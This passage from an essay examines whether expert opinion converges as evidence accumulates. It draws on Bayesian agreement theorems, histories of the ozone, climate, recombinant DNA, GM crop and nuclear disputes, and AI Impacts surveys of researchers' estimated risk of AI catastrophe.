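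They are slower to agree about the coin's long-run behaviour. After 600 tosses d(t) is still 0.23, so their probabilities differ by 23 percentage points on some claim about the long run, such as that the share of heads will exceed a certain figure. By the lecture's approximation, they would need about 14,000 tosses to reduce this gap to 5 points. Blackwell and Dubins proved that opinions eventually merge, but their theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

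Vovk proves a version that does not require the two forecasters to start with compatible opinions. Either their forecasts converge, or the outcomes discredit at least one of them. Two experts who keep making different forecasts about the same series therefore cannot both keep a good record indefinitely.

A forecaster might also be dishonest, like the hired counter-experts Beck describes. Pomatto and colleagues imagine an expert who knows nothing and chooses forecasts only to pass a test of accuracy. If experts may announce any opinion that obeys the usual axioms of rational betting, he can pass any test that honest, informed experts would expect to pass. If they may announce only opinions that merge with compatible ones, an examiner can design a test that he will fail on some possible run of data. The examiner's ability to expose an impostor and honest experts' ability to converge therefore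 depend on the same property of opinions.

### Aumann on agreeing to disagree

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that people start with different opinions and see the same evidence, whereas the game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), assumed that two people start with the same opinion and may see different evidence. He proved that if their probabilities for an event after seeing the evidence are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

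Two people who share a starting point can reach agreement without showing each other their evidence, because each person's opinion reveals something about the evidence behind it. Suppose two geologists both begin with a 10% probability that a dam will leak, which is odds of 1 to 9. One privately obtains a rock sample with a likelihood ratio of 9 and moves to 50%. The other obtains an independent sample with a ratio of one third and moves to 3.6%. They then tell each other only these two percentages. Each knows that the other started at 10%, so each can work out the other's likelihood ratio and multiply their own odds by it. Both arrive at odds of 1 to 3, or 25%.

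They could not do this without knowing each other's starting point. A geologist who hears "50%" from a stranger cannot tell whether the stranger has found worrying signs in the rock or starts with a high estimate for every dam. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe without the evidence or starting opinions behind them, so an expert reading the list has the same problem.

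*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but his statement of the theorem leaves out. One is that both people know which starting opinion they share, and each knows that the other knows it. Another is that both know they each update by Bayes' theorem, and again each knows that the other knows. A geologist who suspects the other of stubbornness or careless arithmetic can no longer infer the other's evidence from the percentage they give.

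Economists later extended Aumann's result to many other situations in which people learn from each other. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) reviews this work and remarks that it seems to take a "pathological model" to keep Bayesians who communicate from agreeing. This makes lasting disagreement look like a sign of irrationality, but only among people who start with the same beliefs and trust each other's reasoning, and experts from different disciplines may do neither.

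### When experts read the same event differently

So far, everyone has agreed about what each piece of evidence means. Suppose instead that two engineers both think there is a 10% chance a new reactor design is dangerous. A pump then fails at one of these reactors, and the backup system prevents an accident. One engineer thinks this is three times as likely if the design is dangerous as if it is safe, because a pump should not fail in a safe design. The other thinks it is only half as likely if the design is dangerous, because the backup would probably have failed too.

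One multiplies their shared starting odds by 3 and reaches 25%, while the other multiplies them by 0.5 and reaches 5.3%. Both apply Bayes' theorem correctly. If they kept to these readings, five such events would take them to 96.4% and 0.3%. Unlike the toxicologists, they also move apart in log-odds, from no gap to 1.8 after one event and 9.0 after five.

Experts could test their interpretations of the evidence against other designs that engineers already knew to be safe or dangerous, by checking how often pumps failed and backups worked in each group. Without known cases to compare, they would have to judge the design and the meaning of the evidence at the same time.

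The statistician Leonard Savage held in 1954 that someone who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing. But the usual proofs assume that both know how often each kind of evidence would appear if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, by the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), starts from Savage's claim and examines what happens when people are slightly unsure of these frequencies.

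Acemoglu and colleagues think people are right to allow some doubt about how to interpret evidence. They use the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site would be strong evidence, and residue at three sites would probably seem conclusive. But if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would begin to suspect their instruments or the local geology, and would become less confident that the programme existed.

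Their main example shows that even a little doubt can prevent agreement. In a version with toxicologists, a laboratory tests a solvent thousands of times. One toxicologist expects about 75% of the tests to be positive if the solvent is harmful and about 25% if it is harmless. Another expects 76% and 24%. Each is confident of their own figures to within a quarter of a percentage point, but allows a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any share of positive results is equally likely.

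The share of positive results settles at 75%. The toxicologist who expected this becomes almost certain that the solvent is harmful. If he began at one in three, he ends above 99.9%. His colleague did not expect 75% from either a harmful or a harmless solvent, so she decides the tests are uninformative and returns to her starting opinion, say a two-in-three chance that the solvent is harmful. Another thousand tests with the same share would not bring them closer, because both already expect 75% of future tests to be positive.

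This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about future observations. The toxicologists agree about those but disagree about what explains them, including whether the solvent is harmful, which is what a regulator wants to know.

Each toxicologist could also have predicted the outcome. Before the tests began, each was about 99% sure of learning the truth and just as sure that the other would not. Each could sincerely have called for more research, expecting it to prove them right but leave the two of them divided.

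### How much doubt does it take?

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people know exactly how to read the evidence, there are very similar models in which lasting disagreement is almost certain. The doubt about how to read the evidence can be arbitrarily small, but it has to take a particular form. The toxicologists' doubt was artificial, because they gave no weight to a result just outside the expected range. In practice, a toxicologist who expected 76% would probably treat 75% as good evidence of harm.

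The economists therefore also study doubts that fade gradually. Whether disagreement lasts then depends on how quickly an expert's probability falls as results move away from what she expected. If it falls very fast, as on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks. The toxicologist who expected 76% would see that 75% is far closer to 76% than to 24%, and conclude that the solvent is harmful. If the probability falls slowly (fat tails), a surprising result is weaker evidence and some disagreement can last.

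Slight doubts leave more lasting disagreement when experts also differ substantially about what the evidence should look like. Suppose both toxicologists start at 50%, and their doubts follow a Pareto curve with exponent 2, one of the economists' fat-tailed curves. If one expects a harmful solvent to give 60% positive tests and the other expects 90%, then by the paper's formula they end up about 26 percentage points apart, even when their doubts are very small. If they expect 75% and 76%, they end up less than a tenth of a point apart.

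Fat tails are plausible for a disputed hazard. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise when people are unsure about their own model, for example when they think results follow a normal curve but do not know how widely the results scatter. A toxicologist using a new test on a new kind of chemical probably does not know the scatter well, though one who has used the same test for decades may.

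The paper also describes how people's opinions can converge for a long time before they diverge. The first observations give only coarse information, which people with slight doubts interpret in much the same way. Later they rely on finer details, about which they differ. In one of the paper's simulations, people know the relevant probabilities to about three decimal places and start with beliefs of one third and two thirds. Their expected disagreement falls at first, starts to grow quickly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 56 percentage points, more than at the start.

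The toxicologists who started at 2% and 40% followed the reverse pattern, moving apart before they came together. A survey that finds experts converging or diverging over a few years doesn't show where they will end up, because the trend could later reverse.

### From ideal reasoners to real experts

The theorems show that more research does not by itself have to drive ideal reasoners apart, which contradicts one strong version of Beck's claim. Such reasoners will converge if they rule nothing out, see the same observations and agree about what those observations mean. But real experts can fail to meet any of these conditions, and the theorems do not establish how often that happens.

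Acemoglu and colleagues think disagreement is in practice "the rule rather than the exception". They describe economists who study peer effects, the influence that people such as classmates have on one another. An economist who believes these effects are small is likely to doubt the data or methods of a study that finds large ones, and so give it little weight. The economist's starting opinion then affects the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds. This can be reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake, but it can also be an excuse for ignoring unwelcome evidence, and nobody can tell which from the mathematics alone.

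Researchers could learn more by asking experts for their likelihood ratios as well as their probabilities. Before seeing a study's results, each expert would say how likely a given result is if the danger is real and how likely it is if the danger is not. If the experts gave similar answers, their remaining disagreement would come mostly from their starting probabilities, and more studies of the same kind should reduce it. If their answers differed, researchers would do better to study what the evidence means. This would be hardest for dangers such as an AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases to check the answers against.

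Convergence would not settle disputes about values, and governments do not always have to wait for it. Suppose a regulator restricts any solvent with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. The toxicologists started on opposite sides of that threshold, at 2% and 40%. After the first finding they were further apart, at 16.9% and 87.0%, but both would have supported the restriction.

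## What happened to expert opinion on earlier technologies

Past disputes over the ozone layer, climate change, recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and nuclear power offer a rough test of Beck's claim and of the theorems about shared evidence. The record consists mostly of official reports, counts of published papers and occasional surveys. These often show how the usual estimate changed but not how much individual experts disagreed. Few polls questioned the same experts more than once.

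### Ozone

The danger that CFCs posed to ozone was unrecognized until mid-1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis. Few people were qualified to judge it. After Senate hearings that December, the committee's chairman said that perhaps a hundred scientists in the whole world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, and that there was little experimental evidence for the theory (Lambright 2005, *NASA and the Environment*).

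Official panels then tried to calculate how much of the ozone layer would eventually disappear if industry kept releasing CFCs at about the same rate.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US National Research Council | 7.5% |
| 1979 | US National Research Council | 16.5% |
| 1982 | US National Research Council | 5–9% |
| 1984 | US National Research Council | 2–4% |
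| January 1986 | NASA, in draft | 4.9–9.4% |

The estimate of ozone loss more than doubled in three years, fell by about four-fifths in the next five, and then rose again, though the theory hardly changed. The calculations depended on the speeds of at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 more driven by sunlight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986), and chemists were still measuring many of those speeds. By coincidence, most of the later corrections lowered the estimate.

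Experts also disagreed about how useful estimates of ozone depletion were. When the American panel announced its estimate of 16.5%, a British government report replied that scientists understood ozone too poorly for such figures to mean much (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur noted that official reports after 1976 "even sharply differed in certain cases".

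Some estimates of ozone loss differed because they assumed different levels of CFC production. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that as much as 60% of the ozone could be gone by the middle of the twenty-first century, far above NASA's figure. But they assumed that CFC production would grow by 4.5% a year, while NASA held it at the 1980 level. A small overall loss could also mask large changes at different altitudes. In one calculation by Donald Wuebbles, who built some of the models behind NASA's draft, an overall loss of 2% was the net result of a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain lower down.

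By 1984 the dispute had nearly ended, and many people regarded CFCs as a non-issue. Meanwhile, the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, and Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring losses above 20% since 1982. Farman distrusted the readings at first because every model predicted a gradual decline. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but Lambright reports that the agency's scientists took the odd values for instrument errors. Farman published the measurements in May 1985. By that October, ozone over the South Pole was about 45% below the level elsewhere.

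Scientists agreed within months that the ozone hole existed, since anyone with a suitable instrument could check, but they disagreed more about its cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, others thought air movements were lifting ozone-poor air into the stratosphere, and a third group suspected nitrogen compounds that the sun produces at the peak of its cycle. In late 1986 Susan Solomon, who led the first American expedition to investigate, announced from Antarctica that her team suspected a chemical cause. Industry and supporters of the meteorological explanation objected. That November, critics set out their case in a special issue of *Geophysical Research Letters*.

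Qualified people who had seen the same data disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, but the dispute was over in about eighteen months. The theories implied different things about the air inside the hole, so scientists could test them by measuring it. The solar theory required a lot of nitrogen oxides, and the expedition found very little. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose steeply where ozone fell. These measurements were far more probable if chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone than under the rival theories, and nearly everyone read them that way. An international panel confirmed the role of CFCs in March 1988, after governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them.

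The models had failed to predict the ozone hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which modellers had assumed were too slow to matter. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in compounds that do not harm ozone, but Solomon (1999) describes how these reactions can convert it into forms that do. Over Antarctica, the reactions take place on the particles of clouds that form in the extreme cold of winter. When sunlight returns in spring, the converted chlorine destroys ozone quickly.

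### When new findings lead experts away from the truth

Ozone experts did converge in the end, but in the early 1980s they had been converging on a figure that was too low. In 2008, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and two co-authors named this pattern "negative learning", in which new technical information moves scientists' beliefs away from what later proves to be the right answer. Oppenheimer also wrote *Learning about ozone depletion* (Crutzen and Oppenheimer, 2008) with Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for helping to found the field. The paper traces the danger to a combination of few observations and simplified models of a complex system.

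The experts in the ozone case reasoned soundly. A chemist who learned in 1983 that a reaction ran more slowly than previously thought was right to lower her estimate of ozone loss. But the more accurate rate also made her more confident in a model that lacked the most important reactions.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors show with a simulation that this can happen to people who follow Bayes' theorem perfectly. The simulated scientists try to estimate the climate's sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. In one version the true answer is 3°C, but a process missing from the scientists' model adds extra heat once warming passes 1°C. As temperatures rise, the scientists attribute the extra heat to a higher sensitivity, and their range narrows around a value well above 3°C.

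The mistake makes their forecasts too low, because the missing process grows in a way that a higher sensitivity cannot reproduce. The 100-year temperature forecasts they make in 2080 are less accurate than those they made in 2000, despite eighty more years of data. They therefore recommend cutting emissions too little, which costs an average of $1.1 trillion (in 1995 dollars) in the economic model attached to the simulation.

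Scientists who share a model easily meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition for merging opinions, so they can come to agree even if none of them gave the truth any probability. Their agreement shows that they interpret the evidence in the same way, which is a good reason to trust them only if somebody has tested the model they share.

Negative learning is hard to use as a guide because experts also lower their estimates when a danger really is smaller than they feared, and the two cases feel the same to them at the time. Someone who cited negative learning in 1983 to dismiss the new reaction rates would have been right about ozone, but the same argument could be used to reject reassuring evidence about any hazard. The idea is more useful as a reason to check whether a falling estimate is supported by observations of the real system and not just by better inputs. The ozone estimates had only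 weak support from observations. When the satellite researcher Donald Heath told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1981 that he saw a 1% global loss, officials called his evidence "mildly suggestive", and Lambright quotes Heath as saying that he "sort of let it die".

### Climate change

Climate scientists now agree almost completely on one question and only roughly on another. The first is whether people are causing the warming.

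John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change or global warming published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause. Of the rest, 97.1% accepted that people were responsible. Critics object that counting papers gives prolific authors more weight and that the readers had to judge what each abstract implied. The economist Richard Tol, one of the sharpest critics, nevertheless accepts that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

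Surveys of scientists avoid some of these problems. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) repeated a question that other researchers had asked Earth scientists about ten years earlier. In the earlier survey, 82% of all respondents thought human activity was a significant cause of warming. In the later one, 91% thought it was the main cause. Agreement also rose with expertise. It was 98.7% among 153 respondents whose climate research record the team had independently checked, and 100% among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous few years.

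The people who know most disagree least, which is close to the opposite of what Beck's claim predicts. Doubters may find it harder to publish, so a test of expertise based on publications may filter some of them out. That may account for some of the last few percentage points, but it explains the trend poorly, because Earth scientists as a whole, including many who never publish on climate, moved in the same direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, moved too. In 1995 its scientists wrote of a "discernible human influence", in 2007 they judged it very likely that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 called human influence unequivocal.

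The second question is how sensitive the climate is. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the sensitivity at 1.5–4.5°C. The IPCC repeated that range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021, after four decades of extensive research, it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, half the width of the 1979 range.

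Climate sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody can double the carbon dioxide in the air and wait centuries for the oceans to warm in response. The warming so far doesn't settle the question, because soot, sulphates and other particles have masked an uncertain amount of it. The same temperature readings could mean a sensitive climate with a lot of masked warming or an insensitive one with little. Scientists narrowed the range of estimates by combining three kinds of evidence with different weaknesses: studies of how clouds respond to heat, the temperature record, and reconstructions of past ice ages and warm periods. A very high or very low sensitivity might fit one of these, but it was hard to reconcile with all three.

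The range's stability is also odd, because the computer models and the evidence changed a great deal between 1979 and 2001. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues (1998) argued that the range had become an anchor. Scientists needed a strong reason to move away from a familiar figure that governments already used, and they could keep it while quietly changing what it meant. Charney's committee attached no probability to its range, whereas the IPCC later defined "likely" as at least a 66% chance.

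An official range expresses a group's joint uncertainty, so it does not show how far its members differ. Expert elicitation, in which researchers interview specialists one at a time and record their probabilities, shows more of this disagreement. In the mid-1990s, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists this way. Most gave best estimates of climate sensitivity within the official range but were very uncertain, while one was quite sure it was about 0.3°C. In a later study by Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues (2010), 10 of 14 experts thought there was more than a 17% chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C. Readers of the official range would not have known that so many experts thought high sensitivity more likely than the range implied.

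Experts have become less certain about ice sheets. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, it could raise sea levels by several metres. Scientists took that prospect seriously in the 1970s, but much less seriously in the 1990s, when models appeared to show that the ice was stable. Floating ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula then broke up faster than any model had predicted. Oppenheimer and colleagues count this as another case of negative learning. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an elicitation of 22 ice-sheet specialists and concluded that expert uncertainty had grown since the IPCC's 2013 report because of doubts about how ice flows and breaks.

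Beck can reasonably cite the ice sheets as support. Good observations widened the range of answers a competent scientist could defend. But scientists had previously been too confident, so the greater uncertainty may have been an improvement.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the viral genes into people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

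In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking all researchers to pause certain experiments. They had no evidence of harm. They could name some possible outcomes, such as bacteria that spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics, but not the probabilities, so they faced uncertainty and some non-knowledge as well. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the suspected danger. But opinion was divided. At the meeting, James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now thought restrictions unnecessary. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who did not attend, soon warned in print that scientists could never recall a new form of life once they had released it.

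Within about four years, most specialists had become less worried. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called in 1974 for a broader pause than Berg's, set out to breed a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. He found that the standard laboratory strain was already much less hardy than he had feared. In 1977 he wrote to the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that he now believed experiments with it posed no danger to people. Infectious-disease specialists who met that year reached a similar view. They reasoned that a bacterium needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, and that one added gene was unlikely to supply them.

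The NIH also paid for a direct test. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in 1979 that the experiments had not covered all the risks and that some preparations of the combined DNA had proved infectious. The NIH eased its rules that year and again in the early 1980s. Laboratories have since combined DNA from different organisms many times without causing the epidemics that people feared.

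This is the clearest example of convergence among the five, but Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote books on the controversy, point out that the people who judged the evidence reassuring were largely people who wanted to do the experiments, and that several important meetings were small and closed. Commercial interest in the technique was also growing quickly. If opinion had rested on those meetings alone, we would have good reason to suspect pressure to agree. The decades of uneventful experiments that followed are much stronger evidence, though nobody had that evidence in 1979.

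The organisers at Asilomar had also limited the agenda to whether the experiments were safe, a question biologists could answer in the laboratory. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, subjects that involve values and that people still argue about.

### Genetically modified crops

The same technique produced crops that resist insects or tolerate weedkillers, which farmers began to plant widely in 1996. Twenty years later, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications and found no sound evidence that food from the crops then on sale was less safe than food from conventional crops. The committee also compared long-term health records from North America, where people had been eating such food since the 1990s, with records from western Europe, where people ate very little of it. It found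 no differences it could attribute to the crops.

A year earlier, Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues (2015) had published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement signed by more than 300 researchers and scholars. They argued that no one had followed people who did and did not eat modified food to compare their health. Animal studies conflicted, they said, and the results tended to match the interests of whoever funded them. They also argued that safety depended on the particular crop, so a general verdict made no sense.

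The two documents contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Hilbeck and colleagues argue that the evidence is too thin to declare the food safe, not that the food is dangerous. The National Academies committee found no evidence of harm in a large body of research, but it also warned against sweeping statements about all modified crops, present and future. The two groups disagree mainly about how much evidence is enough, which is partly a question of values.

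Part of the disagreement is still factual. Health records from whole countries would reveal a large effect on a common disease, but might miss a small effect on a rare one. The records will therefore do little to reassure someone who thinks a small effect is plausible, while people who see no mechanism by which an approved crop could cause harm will consider the question settled.

A list of three hundred signatures doesn't show how common dissent is. When the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2014, 88% said that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Most of those members worked in other fields, so the survey is a weak measure of specialist opinion, and a single survey cannot show whether disagreement had narrowed. Still, the early fears about eating the food, which some scientists shared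 in the 1990s, did not gain support as studies accumulated.

Attention has meanwhile moved to farming. The National Academies committee itself called weeds that have evolved resistance to weedkillers a major agricultural problem, and it found no sign that the crops had made American yields rise faster than before. Disputes also continue over patents, corporate control and the kind of farming a country ought to have. The German molecular biologists and ecologists whom Böschen and colleagues interviewed would still have much to disagree about, even if they all accepted that the maize was safe to eat. Settling one question also opened several others in Beck's example of dying forests.

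### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors were too new for engineers to estimate their risk from a long record of accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead listed the ways in which pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail, gave each failure a probability and combined them. It estimated that a core would melt once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, with an upper limit of about once in every 3,300 years.

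Such a calculation is sensitive to assumptions about what fails together. If a pump and its backup each fail 1 time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both makes the combined risk eleven times as high. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the cables of several safety systems at once.

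Many physicists and engineers criticized the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it also concluded that the study had badly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. More analysis had widened the range of plausible estimates without changing the central one. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

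Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. American power reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident in that time was about 2% if the study's central estimate was right, and 33% if the true rate was one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The accident was therefore about 17 times more probable on the pessimistic figure, and anyone choosing between the two should have moved toward that figure. But it was only about 3 times more probable on the pessimistic figure than on the study's upper limit. A defender of the study could accept the accident as bad luck or as a sign that the true rate was near the top of the study's range.

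Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power found support in the Three Mile Island accident. Opponents noted that operators had misread their instruments for hours during a supposedly unlikely event. Supporters replied that the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. They added that Rasmussen's team had rated small leaks and human error as more dangerous than the burst pipes that had worried designers, and the accident began with both. The accident could therefore raise estimates of the chance of a meltdown while lowering estimates of the harm that follows one.

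Later events did not settle the matter. An official study in 1990 put the risk at one of the reactors that Rasmussen's team had examined at about one in 25,000 a year, close to the old figure. But by the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had had five core meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, roughly seven times the rate in the 1975 study. Many engineers reject the comparison, because no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Excluding those four leaves one meltdown, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

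The published record contains no sign that the spread of expert opinion on meltdowns narrowed much between 1975 and 2011, and no clear sign that it widened. Engineers learned a great deal about valves, cables and control rooms, which probably made plants safer and past accidents an even poorer guide to current risk.

### What separates the cases

The five disputes differed in how quickly evidence arrived, how directly people could measure the harm, how many similar events they could compare, how much money was involved, and how much the argument was about values.

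| | Speed of feedback | Measurability | Comparable events | Economic stakes | Value conflict | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Slow until 1985, then yearly | High | One atmosphere, but a new hole every spring | High | Moderate | Agreed by 1988 |
| Climate change | Decades | High for warming, low for sensitivity | One planet, plus past climates | Very high | High | Agreed on the cause, slow to narrow on sensitivity |
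| Recombinant DNA | Weeks or months | High | A very large number of experiments | Low at first | Moderate, with some issues set aside | Mostly agreed by about 1980 |
| Modified crops | One season for farming, decades for diet | High for crops, low for slight effects on health | Many crops and harvests | High | High | Mostly agreed on eating them, divided on farming and on standards of proof |
| Nuclear power | Decades between accidents | High for parts, low for meltdowns | A handful | High | High | No clear narrowing |

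Measurement seems to matter most in bringing experts to agreement. Ozone experts spent a decade revising a forecast that nobody could check, then agreed in under three years once there was an ozone hole they could fly through and measure. The climate case is unusually informative because scientists had the same colleagues, journals and political pressures for both of their questions, but agreed much faster on the one with more direct evidence.

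Repeating a test helps experts agree for a related reason. Biologists who doubted an experiment on *E. coli* could run another one the following month. But each meltdown happened to a different reactor under different conditions, so engineers could disagree about what it meant for other reactors. The two toxicologists described by Acemoglu and colleagues could similarly see the same results and attribute them to different causes.

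High financial stakes did not stop specialists from agreeing about CFCs or climate change once the measurements were good. The CFC industry was worth about $8 billion, and its leading company, DuPont, argued for years that governments should wait for more research. In March 1988, shortly after the international panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. It also had reason to think it could sell substitutes, which made the evidence easier to accept. Fossil fuels are worth far more, and climate scientists still agreed about the cause of warming. Collingridge and Reeve were probably right that money prolongs public disputes, and it may have prolonged scientific ones too.

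Conflicts over values had a more indirect effect. Experts still agreed on whether modified maize is poisonous and whether the planet is warming, but these conflicts prolonged the wider controversy by giving people reasons to ask other questions or demand stronger proof.

Most of the cases count against the literal version of Beck's claim, that expert answers to a fixed question diverge as evidence accumulates. Experts came to agree more about what caused the ozone hole and global warming, about the safety of laboratory *E. coli* and, less certainly, about the safety of genetically modified food. The ice sheets and the review of the reactor study are exceptions, in which better work exposed doubts that earlier work had hidden. Beck's weaker claim, that research opens new questions, fits nearly all the cases.

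### How far five cases can go

One good counterexample refutes a universal rule, so these cases show that more knowledge doesn't always divide experts, and the ice sheets show that it doesn't always unite them. These examples are much less useful for estimating how often either happens.

Suppose we count expert opinion as having converged in four of the five cases. Even if the five were a random sample of all hazardous technologies, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28% to over 99%. They are not a random sample, because all five are famous cases that people argued about loudly and historians took an interest in. There is little to write about a hazard that every expert agreed on within a month, or one that a few specialists have disputed for forty years without anyone else noticing. Much of the fame of recombinant DNA in particular comes from its having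 ended well.

The count also depends on how one divides the cases. Shared evidence has led experts to agree on what causes climate change, but much less on climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Someone who preferred Beck's view could have listed sensitivity, ice sheets and meltdowns as three separate cases and left out the ozone hole.

Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Recombinant DNA had quick feedback, good measurements, many repetitions and, at first, little money at stake, while nuclear power had almost none of these. Any one of these differences might explain why biologists agreed and reactor engineers did not. The two climate questions make a fairer comparison, but they are only one pair. A proper test would list the hazards scientists had identified by some past date, before anyone knew how the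 disputes would end, and trace what happened to expert opinion on each one.

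## How AI experts' estimates have moved since 2016

Pollsters have been asking AI researchers for probabilities since 2016, which gives a better record of expert opinion than exists for ozone or nuclear power, where historians have to piece it together from official reports. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace that ran the 2023 survey with the median of 5%. Its four surveys show the typical estimated chance of catastrophe rising, but different people answered each time. A newer panel has tracked one group of people, but only since the summer of 2025.

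### Four surveys of AI researchers

For each survey, AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published in leading AI venues. In 2016 it asked them to imagine "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

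In 2022 AI Impacts added two versions of a direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One asked about future AI advances in general and the other about people's inability to control AI. A third version, added in 2023, asked only about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered one of these three versions and the older question about five outcomes. The median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two versions and the older question.

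| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Where they had published | Two conferences | Two conferences | Six venues | Six venues |
| Median risk | 5% (older question) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Machines have an even chance of doing every task better by | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, published the fullest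 press account of the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid").

The researchers gave these answers before the AI agents of 2026 existed, so the answers don't show how those agents changed anyone's mind. Many of the people closest to the technology are also missing from the sample, because AI Impacts takes its names from venues where the leading AI companies now publish less.

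Critics have also objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Wording does affect what researchers report. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% were seriously concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

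Experts can worry about extinction and still be optimistic about AI overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to outperform people at everything were more likely to do good than harm. AI Impacts reported that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result.

### Did the estimate of risk really double?

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may overstate how much opinion changed, because medians can exaggerate small changes when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 48 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If a later survey happens to reach 48 researchers who answer 5% and 52 who answer 10%, the median is 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the mean has risen only from 7.4% to 7.6%.

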